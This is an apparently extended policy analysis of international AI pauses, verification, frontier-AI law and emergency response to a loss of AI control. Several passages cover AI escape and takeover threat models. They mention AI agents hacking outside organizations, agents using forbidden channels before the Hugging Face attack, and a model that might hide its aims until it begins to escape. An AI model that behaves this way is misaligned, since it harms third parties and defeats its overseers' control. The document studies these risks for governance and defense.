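Gan's model assumes that a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. The model adds the effect of delay. During a pause that both sides obey, the gap stays the same but the follower's stock of chips grows, so a secret project launched later takes less time to catch up.

Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to comply. In the example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2, and its victim gets 0.6. The 2.5 comes from assuming that survival is worth 1, full strategic control is worth 4, each side keeps half the control, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and pausing costs 0.2:

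0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5

If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average, their chance of catching a defector within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Gan measures this window from the start of the cheating, so both detection and the response have to fit inside it. A defector caught in time gets only the racing payoff. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when:

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

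Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating:

*m* ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's actual window falls below it at month 18.9, assuming the other side can restart immediately.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Within what both would pay? |
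|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

A fixed inspection standard would therefore fail partway through the pause. Detecting a violation ten months after it began would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began in month 12.

Deterrence in this model also takes much less monitoring than prevention. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a defector in time, just enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce its chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month even at the start, more than three times what the two countries would pay for. Someone trying to prevent a breakout should use the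 stricter standard.

### Which assumptions move the date

All these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan had no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control, and calls the example illustrative. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
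| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The rival is six months behind but has equal compute | Never |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

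In Gan's tests of the model's inputs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute changed the date most. Matched safety research makes the pause safer, lowering the assumed risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%, so cooperation is worth more and cheating is less tempting. The critical window falls to 5.44 months.

Whether cooperation holds also depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The game uses a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulation of the race gives 80%. At 80%, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If Gan instead lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, governments gain so little from a pause that the agreement lasts a tenth of a month.

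Being overtaken may not be decisive either. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and finishes first. A more basic limitation of the model is that its only response to cheating is to resume racing. That may restore the balance between two countries, but it brings back the danger they paused to avoid.

### Testing Plan A

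The most detailed plan for such a pause is *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan assumes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI capabilities rise under a shared ceiling, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

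Each side would declare its chips and move them to data centers the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, reports the project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, defends this estimate in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in a few months with their far larger clusters, which would make the present situation even more alarming. This is a good reason to prefer the plan to an open race, but it does not show that the pause would hold. The legal projects would be paused, so even a slow secret project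 could overtake them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that a longer pause gives a defector more time.

A five-year pause is about three times as long as Gan's main example can support, but Plan A differs from that example in two ways. It would publish frontier research and let China nearly catch up, so Gan's case of equal rivals fits better. For equal rivals, the window *d* months into the pause is:

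*w* = ln[1 + (*e*<sup>*γΔ*</sup> − 1) × *e*<sup>−*γd*</sup>] / *γ*

Here *Δ* is the decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress, and *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. Plan A would also slow the growth of compute, which from 2034 would double only every one to three years. At those rates, with a decisive lead of 12 months and Gan's other inputs, the formula implies that cooperation would be supportable for 22 to 60 months, and for the full five years only at the slowest growth rate.

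Even that is too generous, because it assumes a defector would need a full year at the start of the pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that compute would have been growing since 2030 and, by its figures, would be about a thousand times larger by 2035. Under Gan's square-root rule, research would then go about 32 times as fast, and a year's work would take less than two weeks. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is higher, with research speeding up fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion lasting a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

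Plan A therefore faces two kinds of breakout. A hidden project would have few chips, so it might take years. A government that seized its own declared data centers could need only days, which is too little time for sanctions to work.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless the rival country regularly supplied codes. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new data centers somewhere like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new chips without attacking its home territory.

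Forethought doubts that this would work in time. If detection takes several days, it could come after the explosion has finished or after the defector has copied its weights elsewhere. Kokotajlo replies that research logs would be published as they were produced, so rival companies and foreign governments could watch for violations. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which would let a company cheat between visits. But a METR employee argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the world will probably have to settle for outside auditing, because full transparency would destroy much of the value of companies' trade secrets and give up much of America's lead. If there are only days to respond, outside auditing will not be enough unless the auditors watch continuously.

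A defector could also disable the kill switches beforehand and send troops to defend its data centers. Forethought suggests keeping each country's military away from where its chips are, but it worries most that nobody would order the chips destroyed. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would deter the victim from punishing the defector, since the victim would lose its own chips if it destroyed the defector's. By the late 2030s, the victim would also have to destroy factories and robots to keep the defector from rebuilding quickly. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, and destroying the rest would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

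Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and considers that useful, because it would stop governments from destroying data centers over a tariff. He thinks a country would act if it expected a rival's superintelligence to disempower it. If it didn't act, the danger probably seemed modest, and the world would at least have gained several years to prepare. This reply depends on governments judging the danger correctly, but Kokotajlo's greatest fear is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, and the plan's creators put the chance that the plan or something like it happens at 5% to 20%.

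Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically once they detect a violation. That would remove human hesitation. But it would put AI in charge of weapons under an agreement meant to keep AI under control, and a false alarm could destroy much of the economy.

Its other proposal is more promising. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. A defector would have to build its extra computing power after the deal broke down, which takes a long time. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that spare compute would let developers use safer methods that need ten times as many chips. Better software would also leak to hidden projects more easily. For preserving time to respond, the case for limiting chips first is stronger, because governments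 can allow more chips later but would find it very hard to remove them.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrent that needs no treaty. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state can expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them with AI, so it should gain nothing from trying. The rivals might start by spying on the AI project and secretly corrupting its training, then launch cyberattacks on its power or cooling, and finally bomb the data center.

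The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power can retaliate after it has been hit, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the other side finishes its project. The saboteur therefore has to know how far the project has got. Supporters of the idea can reply that a frontier project is hard to hide, but that makes it easier to locate the project much more than to judge its progress. Even METR's investigators, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much its progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and might attack too late or attack a project that posed no threat.

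Sabotage could also start a war, particularly between nuclear powers. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that could correct a false alarm. Plan A's foreign data centers serve the same purpose. These measures would help more in a crisis that develops slowly than in one where a government believes it has two days to act.

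Iran's experience suggests that sabotage mostly delays a program. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. The 2025 bombing did far more damage, but afterward inspectors knew less about the remaining uranium. An AI project might recover faster, since a copy of its weights can survive the loss of the building. The threat of sabotage is still a useful backup to an agreement, and MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage as a last resort. Without an agreement, the threat gives states a reason to hide their projects and finish them quickly.

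### Whether one country can slow down alone

An agreement with China may take years, so Americans also disagree about how much they could achieve alone. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that the right domestic choices could make the risk very small. Lifland favors an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating either Plan A or a longer halt like MIRI's. He would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

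Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A should perhaps have begun with American regulation, such as a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks China would gain little ground because so much of its progress comes from copying American work.

Gan's model includes that copying and supports a short American pause but not a long one. The leader can stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The table shows the simulated risk of a global catastrophe under different policies. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere. The last column assumes that both countries continue until they reach the top of the scale.

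| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader alone puts 5% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone must use older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader alone caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

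The order of the policies is more informative than the absolute figures, which mean little because Gan chose the inputs to produce a 75% risk for a single country developing at full speed. A rule that researchers must use older models, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, lowers the risk from the leader's own AI. But in the middle column it raises the total risk, because it slows the leader most near the end and lets an unrestrained rival catch up when both have their most dangerous systems. Slowing down evenly from the start avoids much of this problem. A country acting alone should therefore be wary of a limit that has little effect today but becomes severe later.

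It could also lengthen its lead. In the model, halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, adds 1.3 months. Better security at American AI companies would therefore allow a longer domestic slowdown. Plan A would instead publish the research that this security protects, which makes sense only after China has also agreed to stop.

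## Giving the limits legal force and keeping them in force

A country that wants to slow AI development needs laws that could stop any company from training, or using internally, a model that is too capable. No American law written for AI clearly could. European law might, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that nobody has put on sale.

### American rules in force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee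 oversees all three.

The accord covers training, which many laws leave out, but it is only a promise, and a company could ignore it without breaking any law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". A separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models is also voluntary. The government had not published it by September 9, when advocates asked Trump to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

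Three states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

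Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of these laws lets a state block a model. But California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives a published promise to stop some legal force. OpenAI's policy, for example, promised to pause at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. However, a company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also tiny, since $1 million is only 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that makes $50 billion a year in sales.

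California's compute threshold leaves another gap, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

### Europe's law and models that never go on sale

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

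The first test of these powers concerns the agents that hacked outside organizations during the summer. The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

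The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. The Act's preamble partly supports this view. It exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Using a model to write the code for a company's next product might count as essential, and a model that breaks into a stranger's database might affect people's rights.

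Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased model, so on a narrow reading of the law the Commission would have no power over them. The same would be true of a superintelligence that a company kept for its own research. Even if the Commission establishes that it has power over unreleased models, keeping a model off the European market would not stop an American company from using it at home to build the next one. A law meant to prevent a breakout has to apply from the start of training.

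### The bills before Congress

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
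| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

The revenue test is a mistake in a law that is supposed to cover internal use. A laboratory that spent $20 billion building a superintelligence and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

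Unlike the state laws, the bill would let an official stop training or internal use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out this procedure:

1. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order, without warning if the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
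3. A final order requires a written finding. It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court.
5. A violation costs up to $10 million a day, and a willful one is a crime.

An order would normally cover the model, its fine-tuned copies, and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not evade it by distillation. It would also bind anyone who bought the company.

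This power is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" means present or impending. High capability alone would not be enough. If a company finished a model that outperformed every human AI researcher and behaved perfectly in tests, the Secretary would have little evidence to cite in a written finding. If the model was hiding its aims, the evidence might not appear until the model had begun to escape.

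Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. The draft uses similar damage thresholds, but the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

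Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, and says it handles containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER does. A spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that Anthropic had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

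Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles that go much further than the draft. Stanton (2026) lists them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block training and internal deployment as well as release.
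3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with both proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would each override the three state laws on frontier safety. Amodei's outline still lacks the details that would decide most cases, such as how much risk is unacceptable.

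| Instrument | Status | Could it stop training or internal use? | Who has to prove the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | No | Nobody |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | In force now or from January 2027 | No, but California can fine a company for breaking its own promise to stop | The state |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Disputed before release | The Commission |
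| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Yes, for up to 90 days at a time | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Use, but only with a court order | The Commerce Department |
| Amodei's principles | Outline | Yes | Not yet specified |

Congress is not about to pass any of this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

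### Agreements between governments

The new international initiatives are weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

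Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact would have wider reach than the Paris Call because the G20 includes both the United States and China, but G20 declarations need consensus and are not legally binding.

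UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked countries to develop a global framework for AI with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His one-year deadline falls in November 2027. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, AI may already have automated its own development by then.

The United States and China have made a small start together. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump said he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

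An incident channel could give governments more time to respond to an AI's escape, though it does not itself limit anyone's AI. A government that heard about an escape within an hour instead of a week could start closing data centers sooner, and would be less likely to mistake the other side's accident for an attack. The channel would not help against defection, because a defector would not report itself.

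### Designing the body that holds the limit

A legislature can write the first compute threshold into law but is usually too slow to keep it up to date. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold in either direction as algorithms and hardware improve. FRONTIER would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but never lower it. Raising the threshold would spare small developers as compute gets cheaper, but the ban on lowering it would weaken the law. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every 8.4 months, a model trained with about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in two years' time will match one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> today, and the Secretary would have no power over it.

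A threshold could instead tighten automatically. At that rate of progress, the law would divide it by 2.7 each year unless the regulator published evidence for a different figure. Companies could plan for the schedule, and the limit would stay as strong as before if officials did nothing. Under FRONTIER's emergency orders, by contrast, a suspension ends if the Secretary does nothing. The expiry date guards against abuse, but it also allows a distracted or sympathetic Secretary to let a dangerous model's suspension lapse without defending the decision.

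A treaty can also let its members tighten its limits without a new round of ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two-thirds of the members can vote to phase out a listed chemical faster, provided they include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision then binds every member.

Loosening a limit should take more votes than tightening it. Suppose a nine-member board is deciding whether to let companies exceed a capability limit, and each member has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing. If their mistakes are independent, a simple majority will wrongly loosen the limit 2% of the time, while a rule requiring seven votes will do so 0.03% of the time. In practice, the same lobbying or crisis would affect several members at once, so different institutions should appoint them, for fixed terms that end in different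 years. In MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China can each veto a challenge inspection. It would be safer to let each country veto increases in the treaty's cap but not inspections.

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the company can keep using the model until the government persuades a court. FRONTIER lets the Secretary suspend the model first, on a preliminary determination, but the suspension lapses if the government cannot then justify it. Drug regulators put the burden on the company, which cannot sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective. Aguirre would do the same for the most capable AI. This would delay some harmless models, so a law could put the burden on developers only above an agreed threshold and still require the government to prove danger below it.

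Leaving an agreement also has to carry a serious penalty. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice without giving up what it built as a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. MIRI's draft would require a departing country to give up its clusters first, but a government determined to leave might refuse. Plan A's foreign data centers are a stronger guarantee because the chips would already be outside the country's full control. The equivalent for a company is a license to run large clusters, which the company loses if it stops complying.

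### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Under the plan Amodei proposed in September, embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes and finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

In the United States, federal examiners continuously supervise the largest banks. The law entitles them to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order it to stop unsafe practices. Banks help pay for this supervision through compulsory fees but cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. Evaluators embedded in AI companies have some of this access but none of the legal authority. They are there at the company's invitation, which it can withdraw until a law requires their presence.

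Legal authority is not enough if nobody uses it in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noticed serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them. OpenAI's staff likewise saw agents using forbidden channels weeks before the Hugging Face attack but kept testing. A warning from an evaluator should therefore have an automatic consequence. For example, if an evaluator found an unexplained outside connection, the company could be required to stop the run unless it explained the connection within an hour. Only the regulator could then allow a restart.

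How evaluators are paid affects their independence. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, warns that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. FRONTIER's licenses and conflict-of-interest rules would help, but a company could still choose the most lenient licensed organization. A better system would charge companies a fee and have the regulator assign evaluators and rotate them before they get too close to the company's staff.

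Evaluators also need protection. FRONTIER would make licensed organizations immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their own willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This could attract good evaluators to a risky job, but it would remove one reason to be thorough, so the regulator would have to be willing to take away licenses. An evaluator who halts a profitable training run also needs protection from dismissal and from claims for the cost of the delay.

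### The keeper of OpenAI's limits

A Preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has reportedly dismantled that team. Other staff can run the same tests, so this alone does not show that the company has dropped the policy. But enforcing the policy's thresholds depends on people who have time to test models thoroughly and enough influence to delay a release.

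OpenAI has closed a safety team before, within a year of promising it a fifth of the compute the company then had. The team was set up in 2023 to work on how to control superintelligence. More recently, according to Basu, a New York Times investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

A company can weaken an internal limit without changing its wording by moving the leader of the team that enforces it, cutting the team's budget or leaving the team out of the meeting where executives decide. SB 53 requires a company to publish changes to its framework, but it can reorganize the team without changing the text. A stronger law would require each developer to name an officer who can halt a training run, guarantee that officer a minimum staff, and notify the regulator before replacing the officer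 or closing the team. The developer could not train above the threshold until a successor was ready.

### Objections to a powerful regulator

A body that can stop any frontier project would have enormous power. A president could use it to punish one company and help another. An international agency that controlled most of the world's chips would be even more tempting to seize. FRONTIER also might not restrain a superintelligence project run by the federal government, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activity.

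Leaving AI unregulated could concentrate power even more, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence might answer to nobody. The regulator will be less dangerous if it can stop AI projects but cannot run any of its own. It should publish the reasons for its decisions, answer to courts, and apply the same limits to government projects. Amodei likewise wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. These safeguards may be too slow in an emergency, so the regulator should be able to suspend a model immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards.

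Large companies might also shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would apply to its own business, and leading AI companies met at the White House in August to discuss the voluntary federal framework. Smaller labs were unhappy that the government kept the framework private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). FRONTIER would partly address this objection because its most expensive duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion, far more than most startups ever will. Paying evaluators from a common fund and publishing the tests would make it harder for a company to buy favorable treatment. But regulators will still need experts, many of whom have worked for the companies they would oversee, so the law should also limit how soon officials can return to those companies.

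Many Americans also fear that strict rules at home would let China catch up. Stanton reports that Amodei's answer is to combine regulation with stronger controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote access to data centers, better protection for weights and research secrets, and action against distillation. In Gan's model, measures like these gain the leader a few months, which might be enough to make up for a short waiting period but not for a pause of several years. The United States would need China's agreement for a limit that long, and could offer to relax some chip controls in return for limits that inspectors can verify.

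## Preparing for a breakout that has begun

Emergency plans are for the time just before a breakout is complete, when a system has got past some of its limits but people can still stop it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan helps only with the first kind, so governments also have to prepare beforehand so that fewer incidents become irreversible.

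Some governments doubt that they need such emergency powers. Members of Britain's House of Lords called for a power to shut down dangerous AI, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). That is a good reason not to rely on a British switch alone, but the switch could still help if an escaped system were running in a British data center. In the United States, two congressmen introduced a bill in July to let the government shut down rogue models in an emergency, as Scroxton (2026) reported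 in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*.

### The order of action

**Recognizing a breakout.** *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises that the research organization RAND ran in 2025, in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players learned only a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

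Until then they faced incompatible choices, because they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked but needed China's help to lock down networks if an AI had. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of military communications.

Companies also need to know when to call for help. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear threshold in the industry's safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. One possible threshold is that a developer cannot stop a running copy of its frontier model within ten minutes.

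**Deciding who has authority.** *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials would have a quick, lawful way to cut the power to an escaped AI. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. The paper adds that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

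Gruetzemacher would require higher authority for responses that do more damage. Closing a single data center would require the least authority, shutting down networks or whole cloud regions would require more, and cutting power across a country would require a decision at the highest political level. Each step becomes justified roughly when the AI threatens as much harm as the step would cause.

Some responses can be automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall, and reactors shut down when a reading passes a safe level. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. If a system is working to stay free, officials should instead escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

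**Stopping the compute.** In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that shutting down a system confined to data centers is fairly simple technically, but they are not sure anyone could shut down one that has spread across personal computers. Authorities would have to find the machines, which might be impossible. Cutting grid power may not stop a data center. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running on backup power, so a plan needs people on site who can turn off the machines directly.

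**Protecting critical services.** RAND's players wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and instructions for disconnecting it safely, but had neither. Hospitals, water companies and power stations need manual controls and a way to communicate without the affected networks. They also need reserve supplies, because losing digital systems for several days could interrupt deliveries of food and medicine.

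**Warning other states.** Copies of the system may already be abroad, and a sudden shutdown of networks could look like preparation for war. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry the first warning. Chatham House suggests that international organizations also prepare protocols they can use without waiting for governments to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

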